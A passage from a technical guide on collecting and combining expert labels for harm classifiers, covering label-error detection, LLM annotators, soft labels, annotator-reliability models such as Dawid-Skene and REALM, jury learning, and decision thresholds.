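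2. Set a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability that the model gives the category across all examples carrying that label.
3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out.
4. Count the examples in a table of recorded labels against apparent categories. Wherever the two differ, the label is a suspected error.

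Suppose annotators have labelled four conversations harmful, and the model gives them probabilities of harm of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. The threshold for "harmful" is the average of these probabilities, 0.625. The annotators have labelled six other conversations safe, and the model gives them probabilities of being safe of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.20. The threshold for "safe" is again the average, 0.75.

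| Recorded label | Apparently harmful | Apparently safe | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe (6) | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The last conversation labelled harmful has a 0.90 probability of being safe, above the threshold of 0.75, so its label is suspect. The label on the last conversation labelled safe is also suspect, because that conversation has a 0.80 probability of being harmful. The conversation at 0.70 reaches neither threshold.

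The table also gives estimates of the two error rates used to correct the loss. The algorithm scales each row up to the number of recorded labels, so the five counted "safe" labels count as six. Of an estimated 4.2 truly harmful conversations, 1.2 were labelled safe, so the rate of missed harms is 29%. Of an estimated 5.8 truly safe conversations, one was labelled harmful, so the false-alarm rate is 17%. Ten conversations are far too few for a reliable estimate.

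Separate thresholds for "harmful" and "safe" matter when harm is rare, because a model may then seldom assign harm a high probability. If the thresholds are 0.35 for "harmful" and 0.95 for "safe", a conversation labelled safe with a 0.40 probability of harm counts as a possible labelling error, even though the model assigns "safe" a higher probability of 0.60.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a labeling error depends only on an item's true class, and habits shared by annotators violate this assumption. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset with 400,000 labels, found frequent errors that all went in the same direction because nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. A model trained on these labels learned the wrong convention and applied it confidently, so finding the error rate required human review.

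This can go badly wrong, as in the earlier example of annotators who flag 90% of conversations with mourners. The model learns to give these conversations a probability of harm of about 0.90. The annotators also catch 90% of true harms, so the threshold for "harmful" is about 0.90 too. The 198 wrong labels match the model's predictions, so the check doesn't flag them. Many of the 22 mourning conversations that annotators correctly labelled safe reach the threshold and are flagged as likely errors.

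Automatic detectors also miss many label errors in practice. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann, 2025) found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors in datasets of objects in images.

### Finding label errors with LLMs

An LLM can judge an example without training on the dataset's labels, so it won't necessarily pick up the annotators' habits. Nahum and colleagues used four LLMs, each with four prompts, to judge whether a text was factually consistent with its source, and averaged their probabilities. Two experts then reviewed every label in the test samples that disagreed with the LLMs' combined judgment.

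*Adjudicator* (2025) tested one LLM, a council of LLM agents, and the same council with a knowledge graph, which records how the possible categories relate to each other. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity tests when the most common answer among several models contradicted the answer key. An LLM with access to search then checked the flagged questions. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

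*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) compared two ways of detecting errors in an LLM's labels for 898 conversations between programmers. The first flagged a label if a second LLM disagreed with it. The second used a small model that had learned from human labels which kinds of conversation the first LLM tends to mislabel, based on scores for features such as escalation and subtle criticism.

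Precision and recall in the table are for finding wrong labels, not harmful cases.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues, any disagreement | 28–62% | Not measured |
| Nahum and colleagues, LLM confidence above 95% | Over two thirds | Not measured |
| *Adjudicator*, one LLM | 66% | 38% |
| *Adjudicator*, council | 85% | 45% |
| *Adjudicator*, council with knowledge graph | 100% | 98% |
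| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 24% | Not measured |
| Rahman and colleagues, second LLM | 5% | 5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, small trained model | 68% | 69% |

*Adjudicator*'s near-perfect result depended on the knowledge graph, and no comparable database can settle whether a reply is harmful under a risk rubric. The test also used a dataset in which half of the labels were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, the single LLM's precision at finding wrong labels would fall from 66% to about 9%, assuming the same recall and false-alarm rate.

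The second LLM's result is worse than random flagging, which would have had a precision of about 9%. The percentages imply that the first LLM made 78 errors and the second disagreed on only four of them. On a yes-or-no question, the second LLM must have made the same mistake in the other 74 cases, so agreement between two LLMs is weak evidence that a label is right.

Nahum and colleagues found errors in 6% to 21% of the sampled labels, but the experts never reviewed labels that the LLMs accepted, so recall is unknown and the true error rates may be higher. This also biases the corrected test set in the LLMs' favour. GPT-4's score for ranking examples rose from 0.81 to 0.93 after the corrections, but every correction had moved a label towards the LLMs' verdict, and any mistakes that the LLMs shared with the original annotators were still scored as correct.

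For training data, the team tried removing or reversing labels, without asking an expert, when the LLMs confidently predicted a different label. This improved a fine-tuned model by up to 4%, and reversing worked better than removing when the LLMs were highly confident. Developers of risk classifiers should be more cautious, because an LLM that misses a medical danger may confidently reverse a physician's correct label.

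Evidence from medicine is encouraging but limited. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an LLM agent flagged 279 of 1,047 labels in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. Physicians agreed with the agent in all seven cases they reviewed, but with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as 59%. Calculations also have answers that someone can check, unlike most judgements of risk.

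### An LLM as the second annotator

If an LLM could replace one of two experts, double labelling would cost little more than single labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for such decisions. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases, and so does the LLM. The test then leaves out one person, say psychiatrist A, and compares how well A and the LLM match the remaining annotators on each case:

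p_LLM = share of cases on which the LLM matches them at least as well as A

p_A = share of cases on which A matches them at least as well as the LLM

The LLM beats A if p_LLM is significantly greater than p_A − ε. The allowance ε reflects the cost of human labels, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for multiple comparisons. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

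Suppose A and the LLM do equally well on 80 of 100 conversations, A does better on 12 and the LLM on 8. Then p_LLM is 0.88 and p_A is 0.92. A did better more often, but the LLM still comfortably beats A because it only has to exceed 0.72. The allowance ε makes sense when the aim is to save money, but it is largest for experts, whose judgement matters most in a risk classifier. A developer could set ε near zero for severe harms, but would then need many more cases.

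At least one of six LLMs passed with at least one prompt on nine of ten datasets. Success varied with the question. In ratings of emotional support for queer teenagers, every LLM passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten qualities, often ones that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

The test requires the same people to label all the cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws several human labels per case, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a set margin. LLMs passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgement for the LLM to preserve.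 The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues would fall below this threshold on at least four of their eight factors.

Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with six clinicians in Rwanda. Both groups used eleven criteria to rate answers to questions from community health workers. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was very likely within 0.2 points of theirs, on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.1, the best single judge, was equivalent on four criteria. GPT-5 usually scored answers too low, and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually scored them too high. A weighted combination of judges was equivalent on five criteria, but a combination with equal weights was equivalent on only one.

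All the LLMs missed potential demographic bias and gave almost every answer a perfect score, although local clinicians saw problems in some. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.53 between LLMs, 0.32 between clinicians and 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician. The LLMs therefore shared a standard that differed from the clinicians'. Claude cost about $0.12 per answer, about 1/75 of what a clinician cost.

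Even "equivalent" judges may be unsuitable for labelling, because a classifier learns from individual labels and an LLM can match the clinicians' average score while giving high scores to the wrong answers. A newer model with local guidelines might do better, since the LLMs tested dated from 2025 and had simple prompts. The rubric may also matter. Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 matched experts on all 34 criteria tested in HealthBench, which used specific yes-or-no questions instead of five-point scales.

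### Annotators who secretly use LLMs

An expert annotator may also submit a chatbot's answers as their own, in which case the company pays expert rates for LLM labels. If two annotators copy from the same chatbot, their agreement is high and double labelling won't reveal the copying.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for secret LLM use in a short online survey about drones. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using an LLM. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not rule out LLM use.

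Some obvious countermeasures worked poorly. No one on Prolific admitted to using an LLM. If anything, suspected users took longer than others, so rejecting fast workers would not have caught them. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. The team could not confirm who had used an LLM, and these rates for survey participants are weak evidence about physicians working under contract.

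An annotator who only clicks "safe" or "harmful" pastes nothing. For such labels, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for agreement that an LLM cannot explain. The company has its own LLM label the cases, then considers only cases with the same LLM label. In the simplest version, two annotators' score is

score = agreement on the same case − agreement across different cases

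Suppose the LLM labels a group of conversations safe, and two psychiatrists each label 10% of them harmful. Their harmful labels overlap on 7% of the conversations, so they agree on 94% of the group. Labels for two different conversations picked at random match 82% of the time, and the score is the difference, 0.12. If both psychiatrists had copied the LLM's labels, every label would be "safe", both figures would be 100% and the score would be zero.

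The method works less well if annotators copy a different LLM, because their answers may then agree with each other in ways that the company's LLM's answers don't account for. It also can't distinguish copying from honest work if the experts see nothing in the conversations that the company's LLM missed. Asking annotators for a short reason with some labels gives the company more to check, including whether the text was pasted.

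### When cleaning removes a minority view

Dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest, or cases on which annotators disagree, raises agreement but does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. With any of these checks, developers are tempted to do one or the other.

Suppose five psychiatrists label 100 conversations in which users hint that they would rather not wake up. Three always choose "low risk" and two always choose "high risk", and both standards are defensible. The average agreement between pairs of psychiatrists is 40%. If the company drops everyone who agrees with fewer than half of their colleagues, it removes the two who chose "high risk", and agreement rises to 100%. The classifier is then trained on data that no longer shows that two out of five specialists would have escalated these conversations.

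LLM annotators can have the same effect. Calderon and colleagues prove that, with categorical labels, an LLM that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure. Omar and colleagues warn that an LLM can pass their test without matching the views of a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately.

Dropping disputed cases from the training set removes many of the examples near the decision boundary, where labels are most useful to the classifier. Dropping them from a test set inflates the classifier's measured accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of 900 clear cases and 60% of 100 disputed ones. Its accuracy is 94.2% on all 1,000 cases but 98% if the disputed ones are dropped.

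Some annotators are careless and some disputed labels are plain mistakes, so the company shouldn't train on all the labels. It is better to keep every original label on record with the annotator's identity, and to have someone review a label before removing it from training. Gold and repeat items help to separate careless annotators, who fail them, from dissenting ones like the cautious psychiatrists, who would pass as long as the rubric clearly settles the gold answers. The company should correct confirmed errors in the test set but leave genuinely disputed cases in.

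Under this policy, the company pays about $3,700 for 400 more judgements if two experts review 200 disputed conversations. It also has to report lower agreement and lower test scores than a competitor that filters its data. An unfiltered test set will contain some errors that reviewers failed to confirm, so the company should report accuracy on clear and disputed cases separately.

### An acceptance rule for a batch of labels

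Suppose a company has six psychiatrists label 2,000 conversations, selected so that about 400 receive the label "harmful". The company could accept the batch for training if it meets the following limits.

| Check | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 gold items per annotator, half of them harmful | At most 2 missed harms and 2 false alarms | An annotator who misses 5% of harms meets the first limit 92% of the time. One who misses 25% meets it 9% of the time. |
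| 50 repeat items per annotator, a month later | At most 5 changed labels | An annotator who changes 5% of labels passes 96% of the time. One who changes 20% passes 5% of the time. |
| Blind spot check of 300 "safe" labels | At most 2 confirmed errors | If 2% of these labels were wrong, the batch would pass about 6% of the time. |
| Blind spot check of 100 "harmful" labels | At most 5 confirmed errors | If 10% of these labels were wrong, the batch would pass about 6% of the time. |
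| Genuine disagreement in the spot checks | No limit, and the company keeps both labels | A limit would reward the company for leaving out hard cases. |

The error limit for "safe" labels is stricter because there are four times as many of them. A 2% error rate among 1,600 "safe" labels means 32 wrong labels, while 10% among 400 "harmful" labels means 40. An error counts as confirmed if the annotator withdraws the label or a second reviewer finds it clearly contradicts the rubric. The spot-checker should come from outside the team so that they don't share the team's habits.

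The rule has no minimum kappa because kappa depends on how many harmful conversations the company included. But if careful experts disagree on more than a fifth of the spot-checked cases in one category of harm, the rubric's owner should decide which standard applies before anyone trains a model on that category.

The gold items, repeats and spot checks add 940 judgements. If an annotator and a reviewer each recheck 60 disputed labels, the total rises to 1,060 and labelling costs 53% more, or about $9,700. Labelling every conversation a second time would add almost twice that amount.

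The company should review an annotator who fails on gold items rather than dismiss them automatically, because even someone who makes only 5% errors in each direction will fail one of the two limits about one time in seven. With six such annotators, about 60% of batches will trigger at least one review. If a spot check fails, the company should find out where the errors cluster, relabel those cases and draw a new random sample, since the checker has already corrected labels in the old one.

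## Turning several judgements into one training target

Suppose three clinicians label the reply about stopping a blood thinner, and two choose "harmful" and one chooses "safe". A majority vote turns this into the hard label "harmful". A soft label keeps the proportions, two thirds for "harmful" and one third for "safe", and the cross-entropy loss becomes

L = −(2/3) ln p − (1/3) ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's probability of harm. The slope with respect to the "harmful" score is p − 2/3, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 2/3.

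Both targets treat the clinicians as equally reliable. Suppose instead that the two who chose "harmful" are each right 60% of the time, the third is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and harm and safety were equally likely beforehand. If the reply is harmful, these three votes have a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.036. If it is safe, they have a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.144. Bayes' rule then gives

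P(harmful | votes) = 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.144) = 0.20

The soft label describes how the panel voted, while the 20% estimates a fact the panel was trying to establish. The 20% is the better target if the reply has one correct label, but there may be no single correct label to estimate if the clinicians hold different defensible standards.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' accuracies from the votes alone. Their problem was patient records, where clinicians make errors and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to risk labels, the method works as follows:

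1. For each conversation, take the share of "harmful" votes as a first estimate of the probability of harm.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct. Calculate the base rate of harm and, for each annotator, the rates of missed harms and false alarms.
3. Put the base rate and the error rates into Bayes' rule to get a new probability for each conversation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

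The procedure looks for the error rates and base rate that make the recorded votes most probable. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, write the quantity it maximises as

Σ_i log Σ_z p(z) Π_j p(y_ij | z, a_j)

Here z is the unknown true label of conversation i, y_ij is annotator j's label for it, and a_j stands for that annotator's error rates.

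Suppose A and B are each right 60% of the time and C 90%, and all three label 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful. On average, A and B agree on 52% of conversations, while C agrees with each of them on 58%. The method relies on this six-point difference. After the first pass through step 2, the estimated accuracies are 70% for A and B and 72% for C. If only A and B flagged a conversation, its estimated probability of being harmful starts at 67% and is still 68% after one round. It falls below 50% by the twelfth round and eventually settles at 20%. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". With only 100 conversations, chance could easily hide or reverse the difference in agreement.

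The method is more useful than a single accuracy score because it uses separate rates for missed harms and false alarms. If a pharmacist misses half of all harms but raises false alarms on only 1% of safe replies, her "harmful" label multiplies the odds of harm by 50, while her "safe" label only about halves them.

The method fails if annotators make the same mistakes. If A and B learned from the same wrong guideline, they would agree with each other more than with C, and the algorithm would rate C as the unreliable one. It would also assign a high error rate to an annotator who applied a principled standard that most of the others didn't share.

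### REALM: learning reliability during fine-tuning

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per conversation, and the developer fine-tunes the classifier only after it has finished. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability during fine-tuning, and a single label per text is enough as long as the developer knows who wrote it. They model each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

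P(annotator i chooses y) = β_i·p(y) + (1 − β_i)/K

Here p(y) is the model's probability for category y, K is the number of categories, and β_i is annotator i's expertise, from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, summed over all labels. Training adjusts the β values and the model's parameters together. If every β is 1, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

The mixture weakens labels that look like guesses. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it multiplies a label's effect on the model by

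β·p(y) / (β·p(y) + (1 − β)/K)

Suppose there are two categories, the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.20, and an annotator chooses "harmful". The factor is 0.62 if the annotator's β is 0.8 and 0.09 if it is 0.2. The factor also shrinks as the model's probability for the chosen label falls. If that probability is 0.02, the factor for the annotator with a β of 0.8 is only 0.14, so a physician who spots an unfamiliar danger could lose influence.

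Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 models with 80 to 780 million parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 250-million-parameter model on four datasets with real human labels. "Ordinary" means training with cross-entropy on the individual labels, ignoring who gave them.

| Dataset | One label per text: ordinary | One label: REALM | All labels: ordinary | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
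|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM was best on the first three datasets, where crowd workers wrote the labels. Majority voting did worse than ordinary training on two of them. But for these experiments the team kept only the annotators who agreed least and most with the reference labels (150 of each for the personal attacks), so the labels, though real, came from an artificial mix of very good and very bad annotators. On the Reddit comments, where trained raters of similar quality wrote the labels, REALM made almost no difference. A panel of psychiatrists who have passed a qualification test probably resembles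 those raters more than it resembles the selected crowd workers.

The team also simulated three annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions. REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. The largest gain, 50 points, was on a set with two answers per question. Two of the three simulated annotators there were right 10% of the time. The paper calls this "near-random", but random guessing between two answers would be right 50% of the time. In total, 63% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training on them taught the largest model to pick the wrong answer, and it scored 26%.

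The expertise estimates are also less reliable when there are only two possible answers. An annotator who is right 90% of the time should get a β of 0.8, because they would guess on the other 20% of questions and get half of those right by luck. On the two-answer questions, REALM gave such an annotator only 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge that β is hard to identify with two categories, and a classifier that sorts replies into safe and harmful has only two.

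REALM assumes that each text has one correct label and that an annotator who gives a different one is guessing. A psychiatrist who always escalates when a user writes that they hope not to wake up isn't guessing, but the formula can only represent the psychiatrist's disagreement with that label as low expertise. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they aim to recover a reference label and leave modelling different perspectives to other methods.

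### Training on the spread of votes

Soft labels are the simplest of those methods. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, explain them by splitting the cross-entropy loss in two:

L = H(y) + KL(y ‖ p)

H(y) is the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided they are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares. For the blood-thinner reply, the loss is 0.64 at a prediction of 2/3, 0.69 at 0.50 and 1.03 at 0.95, so it is higher for a confident prediction than for an undecided one.

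A soft label from three votes can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it is a crude estimate of the share of all psychiatrists who would call a conversation harmful. Its errors average out over many similar conversations, but those of majority labels don't. Suppose 20% of psychiatrists would call a certain kind of conversation harmful. Soft labels from panels of three would average 20%, but a majority of three would choose "harmful" only 10% of the time, and a majority of five only 6%. Majority voting therefore pushes many low probabilities close to zero, which is a problem for a company that wants to act on them, as it might for suicide risk.

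Singh and colleagues compared the two targets on three datasets: 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, 3,700 texts rated for politeness by about seven people each, and 1,103 hard-to-classify photographs with about 50 annotators each. Soft labels raised accuracy against the majority label from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and did not change it significantly on the other two datasets. They reduced the KL divergence from the human votes on all three. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions in its results table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because soft-label training minimises this divergence. The experiments trained only a small classifier on fixed representations of the texts and images, so they don't show how much soft labels would help when a developer fine-tunes a whole language model.

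Soft labels seem to help more when the data are more ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on ambiguous images, beyond the gain from replacing the original labels with new majority labels, but helped less on ordinary handwritten digits. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) cites a survey that found soft labels beat even gold labels when good annotators had made many judgements per item.

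A developer can get the same effect as soft labels without calculating proportions by including a text three times, once with each of three annotators' labels. The three losses add up to three times the soft-label loss. *Towards Multi-Perspective NLP Systems* (Muscato, 2025) did this with documents on controversial topics, and its best RoBERTa-base model reached an F1 of 47.5, compared with 40.5 using majority labels. The experiments left out documents on which all the annotators disagreed, because these had no majority label.

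### A separate output for each annotator

A soft label records that one clinician in three disagreed, but it doesn't record who. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep that information by giving the classifier one output per annotator. All the outputs share the same language model, and each has its own small final layer. The loss covers only the labels that exist:

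L = Σ_i Σ_j∈A_i ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i))

A_i is the set of annotators who labelled text i, p_j(x_i) is the predicted label distribution for annotator j, and ℓ is cross-entropy. For a new text, the classifier predicts the label each annotator would give, including annotators who labelled few similar texts. The developer can then take a majority vote of these predictions.

The team tested the shared model on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Its F1 against the majority label was 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Training 18 separate models took seven times as long and reached only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model alone. On six emotion-detection tasks, the shared model did better on two and worse on four, but the scores largely overlapped.

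Although F1 improved, the new model missed more hate speech, which is a drawback in a risk classifier. Precision rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. A lower threshold might restore the lost recall, but the paper compares the models at only one setting.

The spread of the predicted votes was arguably more useful than the gain in F1. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured this spread as a variance, which can range from 0 to 0.25. It averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. Among posts that the model passed, it averaged 0.040 for harmless posts and 0.141 for hate speech. A company could send conversations to a human reviewer when the classifier passes them but its predicted votes are split.

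Giving each annotator a separate output becomes impractical with hundreds of annotators. Xu and Jurgens describe models that instead learn a list of numbers for each annotator and combine it with the representation of the text. These models can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and gives each group one output. In its tests on subjective language tasks, this method beat both majority-vote training and separate models for every annotator, and it needed less compute than the separate models.

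### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict individual votes, the developer still has to decide how to combine them. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make this an explicit choice:

1. Train a model to predict each annotator's rating of a text from the text, the annotator's identity and their recorded characteristics, such as gender or political affiliation. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating.
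2. Specify a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men.
3. For each new text, fill the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, and average their predicted ratings. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the median of the juries' averages as the verdict.

The median limits the influence of a few annotators whose votes the model predicts badly. The spread across juries also measures how much the verdict depends on which annotators were selected.

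The team trained the jury model on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gave the same prediction for everyone. A version that knew the annotators' characteristics but not their identities was off by 0.81, so knowing someone's demographic group was a poor substitute for knowing who they were. The standard model's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.87 for white ones. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.60. When online moderators designed their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

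Gordon and colleagues also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose emergency physicians would rate a conversation's risk at 2.2 and therapists at 0.8, and the company flags conversations that average above 1. A jury of eleven therapists and one emergency physician averages 0.92, so the conversation is not flagged. Replacing one therapist with a second emergency physician raises the average to 1.03, which is enough to flag it. A reviewer who knows that changing one juror would reverse the outcome has good reason to read the conversation.

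Most expert panels are too small for this method as published. A company with six psychiatrists can't fill twelve seats at random, although it can weight the six predicted votes differently. It would also be relying on predictions that may be wrong for kinds of cases a psychiatrist has never seen.

### A category for contested cases

A developer can also add a third category between "safe" and "harmful" and train with ordinary cross-entropy on all three. Qwen3Guard's third category, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy of the company using the classifier. Qwen (2025) used models to assign most of these labels because human annotators had supplied few of them, so most of the labels do not record human disagreement.

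The Qwen3Guard team split the training data into two halves. On one half it trained two classifiers, one strict and one loose, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Both classifiers then labelled the other half, and the team marked any example on which they disagreed as "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the process, and used a larger model to help correct labels in the combined data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says that adding safe examples makes a classifier more permissive, but then describes the strict classifier as trained on extra safe examples. The first statement is what one would expect, so the second is probably a mistake.

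A company using Qwen3Guard can treat controversial cases as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's F1 scores on three sets of prompts, measured before the final correction of labels.

| Training and mode | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| Three categories, strict mode | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 |
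| Three categories, loose mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 |

The better mode beats the two-category model by 5 to 10 points on these sets, but which mode is better depends on how strict each set's labels are. The averages that Qwen reports for its finished models use the better mode for each benchmark. A company would need its own labelled cases to identify that mode. The comparison also tests the two-category model at only one threshold, and moving that threshold might have produced some of the same gains.

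"Controversial" in Qwen3Guard therefore means close to the decision boundary of two classifiers. If two psychiatrists firmly disagreed about a conversation but the training labels reflected only one of their views, both classifiers might agree and the conversation would not count as controversial. A company could build the category from expert votes instead, but small panels make this unreliable. If 90% of psychiatrists would call a conversation harmful, a panel of three still has a 27% chance of splitting.

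### Do language models learn the spread?

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can predict how annotators will disagree. They had models with 8 to 671 billion parameters predict what share of annotators would choose a given label when judging hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, or preferences between chatbot replies.

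The team compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Developers train reasoning models partly with verifiable rewards, which a model earns when a program confirms its answer, for example in mathematics. On texts where people disagreed most, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. On randomly chosen texts, the results were mixed.

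Chat models predicted disagreement better when the prompt told them to think step by step, so reasoning in itself was not the problem. On the most disputed texts, the reasoning models had a larger average error than these step-by-step chat models on all five datasets. Compared with chat models that answered directly, the reasoning models had a smaller average error on four of the five datasets when the prompt contained no examples, but a larger one on four when it did.

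Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer teaches models to look for one. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and assumed everyone would apply it the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a small sample and on models that newer ones have since surpassed.

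On the disputed texts, all the prompted LLMs did worse than always predicting 50%. Their average errors were 19 to 29 percentage points, while a constant 50% would have been off by at most 17, because the minority's share was always between a third and a half. Small models fine-tuned on thousands of texts, each with several human labels, beat the best LLM on eight of ten test sets. They were trained to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of votes.

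Asking an LLM for a percentage gave a better estimate of the split among annotators than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Repeated asking was better for predicting the majority label. Experts may therefore disagree about a case even if a model gives the same verdict on it ten times.

Labelled examples from individual annotators may help an LLM predict soft labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted either the soft label of each text or the label a particular annotator chose. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put labelled examples in an LLM's prompt and had it predict individual annotators' labels. Combining these predictions gave competitive soft labels. However, *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that recent studies found only partial agreement between the spread of LLM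 labels and the spread of human labels. A developer who wants a classifier to reflect disagreement among psychiatrists still needs labels from several psychiatrists.

### One answer or several?

The best argument for a single target is that a risk classifier must either show the helpline banner or not, and two users who write the same message should get the same response. Muscato describes a distinction between prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one policy, and descriptive annotation, in which people record their own views. A company that enforces a content rule needs the prescriptive kind. If a clinician misapplies the rule, a soft label would train the classifier partly on that mistake.

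Singh and colleagues argue instead that when annotators legitimately disagree, the correct target is the distribution of their votes, and that a single label makes the model falsely certain. This is persuasive if the developer wants to predict what clinicians think, but less so for deciding what a chatbot should do, because the distribution depends on whom the company hired. A panel with more emergency physicians would give different proportions for the same conversation.

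Combining votes can also produce a standard nobody on the panel holds. Suppose three psychiatrists agree that a conversation needs escalation only if the user has both an intention to die and access to the means. Psychiatrist A finds both, B finds only the intention, and C finds only the means. By majority vote, the user has both, but the conversation does not need escalation. A classifier trained on these majority labels would learn a combination all three would reject. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out a related problem when different people label different texts. One panel's majority may find a phrase offensive while another's does not, so the training labels can be inconsistent even if every annotator was consistent.

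The experiments can't settle whether the majority label or the vote shares make the better training target, because the choice of measure favours one side. Accuracy is scored against the majority label and KL divergence against the vote shares, so using either one means accepting its target as correct. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) notes that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still test them against single labels, and recommends reporting both kinds of measure.

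There is a strong case for training a risk classifier on a single answer wherever the rubric settles the question. Where it doesn't, taking a majority vote makes the policy depend on who is on the panel, without anyone noticing. The individual votes let the rubric's owner see where a decision is needed. Until the owner decides, soft labels or separate outputs reflect the disagreement more accurately than a single answer. The developer can then relabel the affected cases to match the decision.

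### Setting the threshold afterwards

Some of the pressure to settle on one label comes from mixing up an estimate of risk with a decision about what to do. Training can supply the estimate. The decision also depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. If C_M is the cost of a missed harm and C_F the cost of a false alarm, the company should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is higher, which means when

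p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

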